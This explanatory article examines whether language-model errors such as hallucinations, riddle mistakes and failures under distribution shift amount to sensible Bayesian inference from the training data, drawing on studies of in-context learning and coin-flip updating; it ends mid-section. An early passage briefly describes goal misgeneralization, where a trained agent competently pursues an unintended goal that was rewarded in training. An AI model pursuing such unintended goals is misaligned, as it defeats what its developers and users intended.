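# Model failures as sensible inference from the training distribution applied out of context

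## What does it mean to call a model's failure a sensible inference?

AI systems that learn from data fail in a few recurring ways. They state invented facts confidently, rely on clues that happened to work in training, and in some cases skilfully pursue a goal that nobody intended. Some researchers explain these failures as reasonable inferences. They argue that the system gives the response its training data would warrant, but that this response is wrong because the data is misleading in the new situation.

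The core of such a system is a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model an example, compares the output with the correct one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats the process with the next example. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained on text, much of it from the internet. Its input is the beginning of a passage, and the correct output is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant.

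In a demonstration from the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a small model received the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" before and after post-training. The base version treated the message as text to continue, which was a poor way to respond to an overwhelmed person but was what pretraining had rewarded.

The training distribution is the mix of inputs and correct outputs from which a model's training examples come. It includes how common each item is as well as which items appear, so a collection with a thousand copies of a riddle and one copy of its variant is a different distribution from a collection with five hundred of each. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the inputs a model receives in use. A change in proportions is enough to count as a shift, even if none of the inputs are unfamiliar.

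Three kinds of failure come up most often. A hallucination is a plausible, confident statement by a model that is false or unsupported. For example, a chatbot asked for the birthday of an obscure chemist may give a day and year that are both wrong. Another failure is relying on a spurious feature, one that goes with the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which is usually right for a short distance, but the person needs to bring the car. In goal misgeneralization, a model in a new situation competently pursues an unintended goal that earned high reward in training. A program that learned a maze game in which the exit was always in the top right corner may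 still run expertly to that corner when the exit is somewhere else.

### A correct calculation with a wrong result

An input rarely states everything that determines the right response. The word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German, so a model continuing a text after that one word does better if it can work out the language. The language is a latent context, meaning an unstated fact about the input, such as its task, author or setting, that determines the right response.

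Write x for the input, y for a possible response and c for the latent context. Probability theory then gives the following rule:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|x,c) · p(c|x)

The probability that y is the right response to input x is a weighted average over the possible contexts c. The probability that y would be right in each context is weighted by p(c|x), the probability of that context given the input. This average is called the posterior predictive, and the contexts are its hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c) · p(c). The prior, p(c), is how probable the context is before the current input is considered. The likelihood, p(x|c), measures how well the input fits the context.

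Training penalises a language model for giving the correct next token a low probability. The posterior predictive computed with the training distribution's own probabilities has the lowest possible average penalty, but this is guaranteed only on that distribution. Suppose that in use each context still produces the same sorts of input and calls for the same responses, but the contexts occur in different proportions. The prior from training is then out of date, and every prediction that relies on it is inaccurate, even though it was calculated correctly. A doctor makes the same kind of error after moving from a country where malaria is rare to one where it is common, if they continue to diagnose fevers as influenza.

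In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father have a car accident, and at the hospital the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The riddle asks how this is possible, and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In July 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, and their collaborators reported that some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother when the riddle was rewritten to state outright that the boy's father was the surgeon.

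Suppose, for illustration, that the training data contain 100,000 tellings of the riddle, 99,900 standard and 100 altered. A certain wording appears in half of the altered tellings and, through slips and careless retelling, in one of every hundred standard ones. That wording is 50 times as likely in an altered telling as in a standard one, but standard tellings outnumber altered ones 999 to 1, so it appears in 50 altered tellings and 999 standard ones. When the wording appears, the altered reading is therefore right in 50 of 1,049 cases, or 4.8 percent.

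A model that calculates correctly gives "the mother" the remaining 95.2 percent. This accounts for the odd wording, which raised the probability of the altered reading almost fifty-fold, but from only 0.1 percent, so the standard answer is still more likely. On the training distribution, that answer is correct about 19 times in 20 for riddles worded this way. But a tester who gives the model only altered riddles will see it fail almost every time.

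If the training data instead held 50,000 tellings of each version, with everything else unchanged, the same wording would occur in 25,000 altered tellings and 500 standard ones, and the altered reading would have a probability of 98 percent. With evidence this strong, the right answer is the more probable one as long as altered tellings make up more than one in 51 of the total, or about 2 percent.

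The strength of the evidence matters as much as the proportions do:

| Standard to altered tellings in training | Odds by which the wording favours the altered version | Probability of the altered reading |
|---|---|---|
| 999 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.2% |
| 999 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 999 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 98.0% |

If the wording deserves odds of 50 to 1, a model that gives it only 2 to 1 has made a mistake, but it still answers "the mother", as a correct reasoner would. We therefore can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether the model reasoned correctly. The 100,000 to 1 case is harder to reconcile with calling the failure sensible. A flat statement that the father is the surgeon should count for far more than 50 to 1, since hardly any standard telling would contain it. If it does, a correct calculation solves the altered riddle, and the models in the Mount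 Sinai study weighed the evidence badly.

### Three claims

"Sensible inference" therefore covers at least three claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

- Predictability: training statistics predict the error. Someone who knew what the training data contained, and how often, could tell in advance which inputs would go wrong and which wrong answers would appear.
- Fit to training: the same response to the same input would do well on the training distribution.
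- Correct weighing: the model gives the evidence in the input the weight it deserves, and errs only because the prior it took from training is wrong for the new situation.

Correct weighing is the most demanding of these. A model that has the training probabilities right and combines them properly will do as well on the training distribution as any model could, and its errors elsewhere will follow from the training statistics. But a model can do almost as well in training without weighing the evidence, so good training performance is weak evidence of good reasoning. On the illustrative figures above, a model with the crude rule "if it looks like the surgeon riddle, answer 'the mother'" gets 100 tellings wrong out of 100,000. A perfect reasoner still gets at least 50 wrong, because it answers "the mother" whenever it meets the ambiguous wording. Weighing the evidence therefore saves at most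 50 errors in 100,000, and training puts very little pressure on a model to learn it.

A failure can also be predictable when the response does not fit the training data. For example, a model may garble messages in a rare code because it saw few examples of that code. The code's rarity makes the failure predictable, but the garbled message would have been just as wrong in the training data. The model lacked practice, and it is a stretch to call its failure an inference.

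### What else could cause the errors

The simplest alternative explanation is random error. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) treats a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a slightly imperfect copy of an ideal model that always solves the task. It derives a formula for accuracy from assumptions about how the deviations are distributed and how they grow with task complexity. The formula fitted almost all cases in a test of three models on eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts. Noise of this kind should scatter the wrong answers and worsen as tasks get more complex, whereas a misleading prior should pull answers toward whatever was common in training, even when the task is short.

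Another candidate is inductive bias, a preference, due to the architecture or training algorithm, among solutions that fit the training data equally well. In the maze game, "go to the exit" and "go to the top right corner" earn the same reward on every training level, so if the program learns to go to the corner, the data do not explain why it learned that goal instead of the other. One can reply that the program started with a prior in favour of corners, but that prior comes from the network's design and cannot be predicted from the statistics of the training data.

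The course of training may also matter to whether a failure counts as a sensible inference. According to *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), erroneous preferences in language models typically emerge early in training and then stabilise, which suggests that the model locks into an incorrect representation and reinforces it. A learner that followed the evidence would keep revising its preferences as it saw more text, unless the text supported the error.

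Finally, a model may lack the means to work out the answer. A transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that has to answer at once can fail on a question that needs many steps. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on familiar puzzles and on versions with small changes that made them trivial. The models did well on the familiar puzzles, the best of them almost perfectly, but much worse on the changed ones. Instructing the models to think in a structured way reliably improved their results but did not close the gap. Too little computation may therefore explain part of the failure, but the rest must have another cause.

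These causes can act together. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces errors to training itself, which fits a model to the distribution of language, and acknowledges that a particular architecture can add more. For the inference view to hold, a good share of failures must show signs of a misleading prior and be failures that noise, bias or incapacity would not have produced.

### From rational analysis to the "base model lens"

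The idea is older than language models. In his 1990 book *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, the psychologist John R. Anderson proposed a method for studying the human mind called rational analysis. The researcher specifies the goal of a mental capacity, describes the environment to which it has adapted, assumes as little as possible about the limits of the mind's computing power, and derives the best possible behaviour. The researcher then compares this with what people do and revises the analysis if the two differ. Anderson wrote in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991) that the predictions come from the statistics of the environment and not from an assumed structure of the mind. For example, he could predict much of the pattern in which things people recall more easily from how often and how recently they had needed them. Chater and Oaksford, in *Ten years of the rational analysis of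 cognition*, contrast this approach with the traditional picture of the mind as a rather arbitrary collection of mechanisms with equally arbitrary limitations.

Critics called such explanations "just-so stories". Nobody has a full record of the environment that shaped human memory, so a theorist can always imagine one that fits the data. Language models are a better subject in this respect. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that people wrote down the training objective explicitly, so an analysis can start from there. The training data also exist, but the companies that own the leading systems mostly keep them private, and a guess about their contents can become another just-so story.

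In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied Anderson's approach directly to language models. Anderson had described the problem a mind solves in terms of its goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, they replaced these with the training task, the training distribution and the architecture. A mismatch in any of these can cause trouble, and they found a human parallel for each. Back pain comes from walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs. A taste for fatty food helped people where such food was scarce, but harms them where doughnuts are cheap. The blind spot in the eye results from how the optic nerve leaves the retina. The taste for fat is the closest parallel to the failures that the inference view describes.

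Few authors hold all three claims at once. McCoy and colleagues argue for predictability. They reason from Bayes' rule that the most probable output is the one that maximises P(input|output) · P(output), so common outputs have an advantage. This advantage should vanish when a model decodes a cipher, because only one output fits the input. But a network's estimate of the fit is never perfect, so several outputs remain plausible and the model tends to produce the common one, as their experiments found. The explanation therefore depends on the model estimating the fit imperfectly. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that language models actually compute a likelihood and a prior, only that their behaviour should look as if they did. Ku and colleagues similarly argue that a Bayesian ideal is useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because departures from the ideal show where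 another kind of explanation is needed.

Other recent versions of the idea differ in how much reasoning they attribute to the model. In the persona selection model, a chatbot's character is itself inferred from training. Hu and colleagues use the weighted sum over contexts given above, but their main theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the odds between the right reading and the tempting one, so it doesn't support the claim that the model weighs contexts correctly.

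A post on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, gave the approach a popular name, *the base model lens*. The post attributes what it calls "stupid errors" to habits that a model picks up in pretraining and that post-training fails to remove. Its main example is the surgeon riddle. Pretraining contains many copies of the original riddle and very few variants, so the model learns a dedicated route to the memorised answer. For lack of counterexamples, that route also becomes active on variants and overrides the model's better reasoning. The post compares this to driving a car whose steering works in reverse, where the driver understands the situation but turns the wrong way out of habit. This account supports the claim that the failure is predictable, but comes close to denying that the model weighs the evidence correctly. A footnote adds that models can give the memorised answer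 even after they have spotted the change in wording, which is hard to describe as giving that change proper weight.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) disagree most sharply with calling these failures sensible. In *The Riddle Riddle*, they gave nine models popular riddles along with altered versions that call for a literal answer. They consider the reply that expecting a trick is statistically rational if nearly every riddle in the training data has one, but argue that, whatever the process is called, the models do not evaluate whether the content of the problem warrants a trick. With extended reasoning switched off, however, the models used a trick reading on 82.7 percent of the genuine riddles and 49.7 percent of the altered ones. Changing a few words made a large difference, so the content did affect the models' answers to some extent, though whether it affected them enough is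 still in dispute.

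## When does a trained network treat its training tasks as a prior?

Nobody can say exactly how much weight a chatbot should give to an altered line in a riddle, because nobody knows what prior its training data would justify. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small networks on tasks they invent. They can then work out the ideal answer to every input and compare the network's answers with it.

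Most such experiments concern in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability. OpenAI had not trained it to learn from examples, and ordinary documents rarely look like this list.

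### Inferring the kind of document

Xie and colleagues start their explanation with ordinary text. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model will predict the rest better if it can tell from the first sentence that the text is a biography. The model can use the same ability to find the pattern that the examples in a prompt share. The examples are evidence about a latent context, which the paper calls a concept, and the model's answer is the posterior predictive over concepts.

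To prove that this can work, they defined an artificial language in which every document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each. Each document's concept sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A document generator picks a concept from a prior and uses it for the whole document, so the training distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models, one for each concept.

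A prompt in this language consists of short examples that share a concept, with a separator such as a line break between them. Each example starts afresh, so the prompt is unlike the training documents. After "German", a biography would go on to an occupation, not to "Mahatma Gandhi". The model must therefore infer the concept from text that is improbable even under the correct concept.

The main theorem concerns an ideal model that matches the training distribution exactly. The proof compares the probability of the prompt under a wrong concept with its probability under the right one. Each further example multiplies the ratio of the first to the second by some factor. If the factor is typically one half, the ratio falls to about a millionth of its original value after 20 examples. The unnatural joins between examples can raise the ratio. Xie and colleagues prove that if, for every wrong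 concept, the information inside each example outweighs the possible error from the joins, then the ideal model's top answer approaches the best possible answer as the number of examples grows. When some concepts are too similar to meet this condition, they prove under further assumptions that the bound on the extra error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

The proof also assumes that the prompt's concept is one of the training concepts, so it does not cover new tasks. It applies to a real network only as far as the network resembles the ideal model.

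Their experiments used a synthetic dataset called GINC, which has 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens, generated from five equally likely concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. Both became more accurate when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones. When the training data had only one concept, or had random transitions between tokens, a transformer did not learn from the examples. A transformer trained on all five concepts also failed on prompts from five new ones, as expected if its prior covers only the concepts from training.

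Other results from GINC do not follow from the theorem. With the smallest vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer fitted the training distribution slightly better than an LSTM, but it got 84.7 percent of the prompts right, compared with 95.8 percent for the LSTM. Rearranging the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. The theorem assumes a model that fits its training distribution perfectly, so it cannot explain differences between architectures, and it gives no reason to expect order to matter so much.

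### Few training tasks or many

GINC has only five concepts. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied the effect of increasing the number of training tasks, or task diversity. Each task was a linear regression problem defined by a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example pairs an input x, also a list of eight numbers, with an output y = w·x + noise, where w·x means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. A prompt holds up to 16 examples, and the network has to predict each output from the examples before it.

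Before training, the researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution, and every training prompt used one of them. Two ideal predictors are possible here, and both have exact formulas. The memorizing predictor, as later work calls it, has the fixed set as its prior. It averages the training tasks, weighting each in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the noise variance. In most of these experiments σ² was 0.25, so a task whose E is higher by 1 gets about a seventh of the weight. The generalizing predictor has the whole normal distribution as its prior. In this setting it is the same as ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits the examples while pulling the estimates slightly toward zero.

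With up to about 64 training tasks, the network did as well as the memorizing predictor on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks and came close to ridge regression. The effect of adding training prompts per task also changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More prompts made the network's predictions more like the memorizing predictor's below the threshold but closer to ridge regression's above it, even though all the prompts came from the same fixed set of tasks.

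This second effect is why the title includes the word "non-Bayesian". The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution, so training pushes a network toward imitating it. Above the threshold, unlike a reasoner whose prior was the training distribution, the network ended up with a training loss above this minimum and solved new problems better as a result.

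Raventós and colleagues tested two less interesting explanations. The network did better on new tasks than a memorizing predictor that used a blurred version of the training set, even when they tuned the blur to do as well as possible on those tasks. This suggests that the network was not just failing to tell so many tasks apart. Stopping training too early did not seem to explain the result either, since the threshold stayed where it was when they trained smaller networks for four times as long. When they made the problems harder by increasing the length of w from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only from roughly 16,000 tasks to 65,000, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible ones grows exponentially with that length.

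These results support the inference view when there are few training tasks, because the network then fails on a new task just as a correct reasoner with the wrong prior would. They count against a simple version of the view when there are many, because the network does not make the errors expected if its prior were the training set.

### An unfamiliar urn

A smaller example shows how much the two predictors can differ. Suppose that the training urns contain only red and blue balls, and that half of the urns are 90 percent red and half are 10 percent red. We then draw ten balls from a new urn whose proportions match neither kind, returning each ball before drawing the next, and get six red and four blue.

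The memorizing predictor has only two hypotheses. Under the first, the draws have a probability proportional to 0.9^6 × 0.1^4, and under the second to 0.1^6 × 0.9^4. The first is 81 times as large, so the predictor gives the mostly red urn a probability of 81/82. Its prediction for the next ball is

(81/82) × 0.9 + (1/82) × 0.1 = 0.89,

or 89 percent red. The generalizing predictor starts from a uniform prior, under which every proportion of red balls is equally likely. The posterior predictive then has a simple form. Add one to the count of each colour and take the share of red, which gives (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 58 percent.

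| Draws so far | Memorizing predictor: next ball red | Generalizing predictor: next ball red |
|---|---|---|
| 5 red, 5 blue | 50% | 50% |
| 6 red, 4 blue | 89% | 58% |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 90% | 60% |
| 9 red, 1 blue | 90% | 83% |

More evidence does not help the memorizing predictor. After 100 draws it assigns almost all its probability to the mostly red urn, because the only alternative fits even worse. The last row shows why training still favours the memorizing predictor. If the urn is one of the training urns, its prediction of 90 percent is exactly right, and the generalizing predictor needs many more draws to reach that figure.

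### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that a network can be rational and still end up with the generalizing predictor. They trained transformers in three settings, with 4 to 4,096 tasks. In the first, the network predicts the next ball from an urn with at least eight types of ball. The second is linear regression, much as above. In the third, the network labels an item after a list of labelled items. The list includes a noisy copy of that item, so the network can either look up the label in the prompt or recall it from training.

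In all three, the networks moved between memorizing the training tasks and generalizing to new ones. Training on more tasks made them generalize. At intermediate task diversity, a network generalized at first, then switched to memorizing as training went on and lost much of its ability to handle new tasks. Very early in training, neither a memorizing nor a generalizing predictor describes the network well. In linear regression, it may begin with the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that gives the lowest average training loss when the input is ignored.

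The theory treats training itself as an inference about which predictor to use. The network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, and the weights depend on the log-odds of memorizing against generalizing:

log-odds = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the average training loss. The exponent on N makes the evidence for memorizing accumulate more slowly than the data, since networks learn less and less from each further example. ΔK is the extra complexity of the memorizing predictor. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a program and measured the compressed size of the program and any data it needs. The memorizing program needs a table of every training task, so its compressed size grows with task diversity, while the generalizing program stays short. They raised each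 size to a power β, which sets how heavily a network penalises complexity.

Early in training, N is small, the complexity term dominates, and the network generalizes. Later, the loss term can outweigh the complexity term, and the network switches to memorizing. If the log-odds are zero, the weights are equal, and the network would give a 74 percent chance of red for the urn above, halfway between 89 and 58 percent.

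Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' outputs, using 80 percent of the combinations of training time and task diversity and keeping the rest for testing. The formula predicted the outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression (1 is a perfect fit), an average rank correlation of 0.97 for urns, and an average agreement of 0.92 for classification. The theory also made a new prediction, which held, that the training time before a network switches to memorizing grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. At the two highest levels of diversity tested, however, the switch came later than the formula predicts.

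On this account, the dispute over the word "Bayesian" is about assumptions. The generalizing predictor is not optimal for the set of training tasks, but choosing it can be optimal for a learner that prefers simple solutions and uses data inefficiently. That seems right, but it changes what the inference view claims, because a preference for simplicity is an inductive bias that the network brings to the data. A researcher can partly measure this bias without looking at the network, by compressing two programs. But β has to be estimated from the network's behaviour, and it was lower in wider networks, which memorized more.

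The formula also weights the two predictors by training alone, whereas a careful reasoner would adjust the weights after seeing the draws in the prompt. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the urn is of a new kind, and ten draws then give six red and four blue. That result has an average probability of 0.56 percent under the training urns and 1 in 11 under the uniform prior, so the 5 percent should rise to 46 percent. The researchers applied the formula only to prompts from tasks in the training set, so its success does not show how a network combines the two predictors when the urn is new.

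### Circuits and the race between them

Matching outputs are indirect evidence about what a network computes. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (April 2026) analyzed the circuits inside a small two-layer transformer, meaning the groups of components that carry out a particular computation. They trained it on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains over ten symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before.

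They found four phases, depending on whether the network memorizes or generalizes and on whether it uses the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs. The best generalizing circuit is an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the prompt and what followed them. The best memorizing circuit turns every neighbouring pair into a vector and averages these vectors over the prompt. A later layer converts the average, called a task vector, into a prediction for the current symbol.

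To test this reading, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector the network computed for a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The predictions then followed the transition probabilities of the first chain. The researchers also trained simple decoders on the task vectors and concluded that the vectors represent how probable each training chain is given the prompt. So in this phase the network computes something close to a posterior over its training tasks and uses it, rather than only behaving as if it had one.

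Whether a network enters this phase depends on how many chains it is trained on. With fewer than about 94, it memorizes them and never forms the induction head. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, it generalizes first and memorizes later. Above that, it appears to keep generalizing, because it lacks the capacity to store and retrieve so many chains. The upper figure was extrapolated from how long networks took to start memorizing, and a second method gave a figure nearer 5,000.

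The lower threshold is harder for the inference view to explain because it comes from competition between two circuits. The circuit that becomes useful first receives more of the training signal, leaving less for the other. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, changing only the random starting weights. Some soon formed an induction head, while others still had not when training ended. When they slowed the generalizing circuit's learning, the threshold roughly doubled, even though the data and architecture were unchanged. When they sped up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold.

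A trade-off between loss and complexity cannot explain why identical networks trained on identical data split into two groups, since loss and complexity are the same for all of them. The trade-off may still describe what networks do on average, or after long training. But near the threshold, knowing everything about the training data is not enough to predict whether a particular network will fail on a new chain.

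The upper threshold is relevant to a disagreement between the earlier studies. Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on very many tasks became steadily more like the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues report a slow drift toward memorizing even at high task diversity, and their formula implies that most networks would eventually memorize. A limit on capacity would stop the drift, but such a limit is hard to confirm because the training loss keeps falling slowly and a network might still memorize with more training.

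### When the inputs shift

So far only the tasks have been new. Distribution shift can also change the inputs while the tasks stay the same, which gives a cleaner test. What an example reveals about a task depends on how the output relates to the input, not on how common such inputs were in training, so the ideal predictor from training remains ideal. It may make larger errors if the new inputs are less informative, but if the network's error exceeds the ideal predictor's, the network has departed from correct inference.

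Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, a paper first posted in October 2025, prove a limit on that further error. They split a network's total error into two parts. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has after the examples. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's predictions and the ideal predictor's. Their theorem on distribution shift has the form

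change in the Bayes gap ≤ constant × distance between training and test prompts.

The distance measures how far the training prompts would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the test prompts. The constant is larger if small changes in the prompt can greatly change the network's output or the ideal one. The theorem only gives an upper bound on the gap that grows in proportion to the shift. The gap itself may stay level or even shrink, although the paper describes it as growing in proportion. The theorem also assumes bounded inputs and a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, though the argument extends to other networks that are smooth enough. In the main experiments, a standard transformer closely matched the ideal predictor, but the training and test inputs came from the same distribution.

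*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) did test networks under shift. The tasks were polynomials of degree one to six without noise, so a few examples determine the whole function. In training, the inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1. The transformers were almost perfect in that range but failed when the test coefficients came from a wider one. The table compares their mean squared error on straight lines (degree one) with that of kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel, a standard curve-fitting method, given the same examples.

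| Range of test coefficients | Transformer | Kernel ridge regression | A reasoner who caps coefficients at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.00009 | 0.2 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.0002 | 1.2 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.0007 | 5.7 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.0023 | 32.4 |

The last column gives calculated, rather than experimental, errors for a reasoner who is certain from training that no coefficient is larger than 1 and who attributes any misfit to noise. Given a steeper line, this reasoner chooses the nearest permitted one. Its errors are somewhat larger than the transformer's and grow in much the same way. The transformer's collapse under wider coefficients therefore does not count against the inference view, because a sensible reasoner with the training prior would collapse too.

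The results for wider inputs are harder to explain as inference. When only the final input falls outside the familiar range, the examples still determine a line of a familiar kind, and a reasoner would extend it. The network's predictions instead level off at fixed values, regardless of the examples. The error also grew in a more complex test with ten-dimensional inputs, when the inputs came from a wider range and the function stayed the same.

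Naim and colleagues trace these failures to two features of the architecture, normalization and attention. Just before the output, a standard transformer normalizes its internal vector, rescaling it to a limited size. They prove that this puts a fixed limit on the size of the network's predictions, so the network cannot follow a line indefinitely. Attention determines how much each example contributes to the prediction. As the final input moved further from the training range, attention in the first layer concentrated on fewer items, until the network was effectively using about 1.8 of them on average and giving almost no weight to most of the available evidence.

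Both effects are real, but they do not explain the whole failure. A network trained without the final normalization was just as accurate in the familiar range, but its error on the widest coefficients was 35.98, which is worse than before. Spreading attention more evenly, whether after training or throughout it, did not restore performance either. Something else must contribute, and inductive bias is the obvious candidate. Training contains no inputs beyond 1, so the data are equally consistent with a line that continues and one that levels off, just as training in the maze game was equally consistent with heading for the exit and heading for the corner.

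### From small networks to large ones

Small networks are useful for refuting general claims because one clear counterexample is enough. A single case can show that a network can learn something other than the posterior predictive of its training distribution, or that it can perform almost perfectly in training without learning a method that works elsewhere. The circuit analysis also shows that a transformer can represent a posterior over its training tasks, which critics of the inference view might have doubted.

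The thresholds from the regression experiments do not transfer to other models. A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, about an eighth of the figure for the larger one. Raventós and colleagues also say that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure its diversity. Larger networks can memorize more, but they also train on far more varied data, so it is hard to say which predictor a language model should resemble. The answer may differ by topic. A model could have a general method for addition, which appears in many forms, and a stored answer for a riddle that appears thousands of times in nearly the same words.

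Some of the failures may not carry over to language models. The limit on output size matters when a network has to produce a large number directly. A language model instead scores every possible token and chooses among them, and a limit on the scores does not stop any token from getting the highest one. Concentrated attention could also affect language models, but these experiments do not show that it does. The findings of Naim and colleagues are more directly relevant to the small transformers already used to make predictions from tables of data, since those networks also learn from examples in the prompt and are often given data unlike their training data.

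Language models also go through post-training and can write out many steps before answering, whereas the small networks answer immediately. To learn whether a model with these advantages gives evidence its proper weight, researchers need to test belief updating in pretrained models directly.

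## Do large language models update correctly on the evidence in a prompt?

Nobody knows the right prior for a model trained on much of the internet. But after enough coin flips, nearly every reasonable prior leads to the same estimate of how often the coin lands heads, so a researcher can show a model many flips and compare its prediction with that estimate.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, did this with small models whose weights anyone can download, including Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, Phi and OLMoE. For most of these models, they compared a base version with one that had gone through instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

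The researchers first tested the models without showing them any flips. They gave each model 50 versions of an unfinished sentence, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads, some of them strongly. This is probably because the models learned about coins from text rather than from observing flips. "Tails" seems to be the rarer word, since some of the models have no single token for it and have to split it in two. If people do write "landed on heads" more often, the preference fits the training data and is wrong only as a belief about coins.

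The researchers then stated in the prompt how often the coin landed heads. Models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the figure was 0 or 100 percent, but they were also biased toward heads.

Actual flips in the prompt had more influence. Three flips brought the predictions much closer to the coin's true rate, and more flips brought them closer still, but a gap remained even after 100. In a separate family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, size made no clear difference.

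### Is the prior or the updating at fault?

For a coin, Bayes' rule reduces to counting. A common way to describe a prior about a coin is the Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which works like a memory of α earlier heads and β earlier tails. After n flips with k heads, the belief becomes

Beta(α + k, β + n − k),

and the probability of heads on the next flip is (α + k)/(α + β + n). Suppose a model's prior is worth seven heads and three tails, so that it starts at 70 percent. If 2 of the next 10 flips are heads, its prediction should fall to 9/20, or 45 percent. If 20 of the next 100 are heads, it should fall to 27/110, or 25 percent, and the prior then matters little.

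To see whether models update like this, Gupta and colleagues gave them 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75 to 25 percent halfway through. The plain formula did not fit the models' predictions, but a modified one fitted better, in some cases almost perfectly. It multiplies both counts by a discount γ before adding each new flip, so older flips lose influence. With γ = 1, all flips would keep their full weight, but the fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that poor priors cause most of the error.

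The fitted discounts make this conclusion hard to accept. After many flips, the two counts add up to 1/(1 − γ). For the base version of Llama 3.1, with a γ of 0.88, that is about eight flips. For the instruction-tuned version, with a γ of 0.47, it is fewer than two, and the latest flip makes up more than half of the estimate. Favouring recent flips is reasonable if the coin may change, but a single change in 100 flips does not justify disregarding nearly all of them. The discount also shrinks the prior. With a γ of 0.88, a prior worth ten flips is worth fewer than three after ten flips and practically nothing after 100, so the prior cannot explain errors that persist through a long run of evidence.

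An earlier result on text classification better supports the idea that the prior is at fault. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) tested how well 12 models labelled texts after seeing a few labelled examples. In one task, GPT-2 XL, a small early model, judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. It scored a randomly chosen positive review higher than a randomly chosen negative one more than 95 percent of the time on average. But it answered "positive" too often, so many of its labels were wrong.

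The proposed correction divides the probability of each label by the average probability the model gives that label across reviews it generates. If that average is 96 percent for "positive", a review that the model rates as 83 percent positive becomes 17 percent positive. The correction raised a standard accuracy score by up to 27 points across 12 tasks, so correcting the prior repaired much of the error. However, a good ranking of the reviews shows only that evidence moves the model's probabilities in the right direction, because a model that gave all the evidence twice the correct weight would rank the reviews in the same order.

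### Testing a model on its own predictions

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduces a test that does not require knowing the prior. It applies to exchangeable data, meaning observations whose order carries no information, such as flips of the same coin or the results of patients in a well-designed drug trial.

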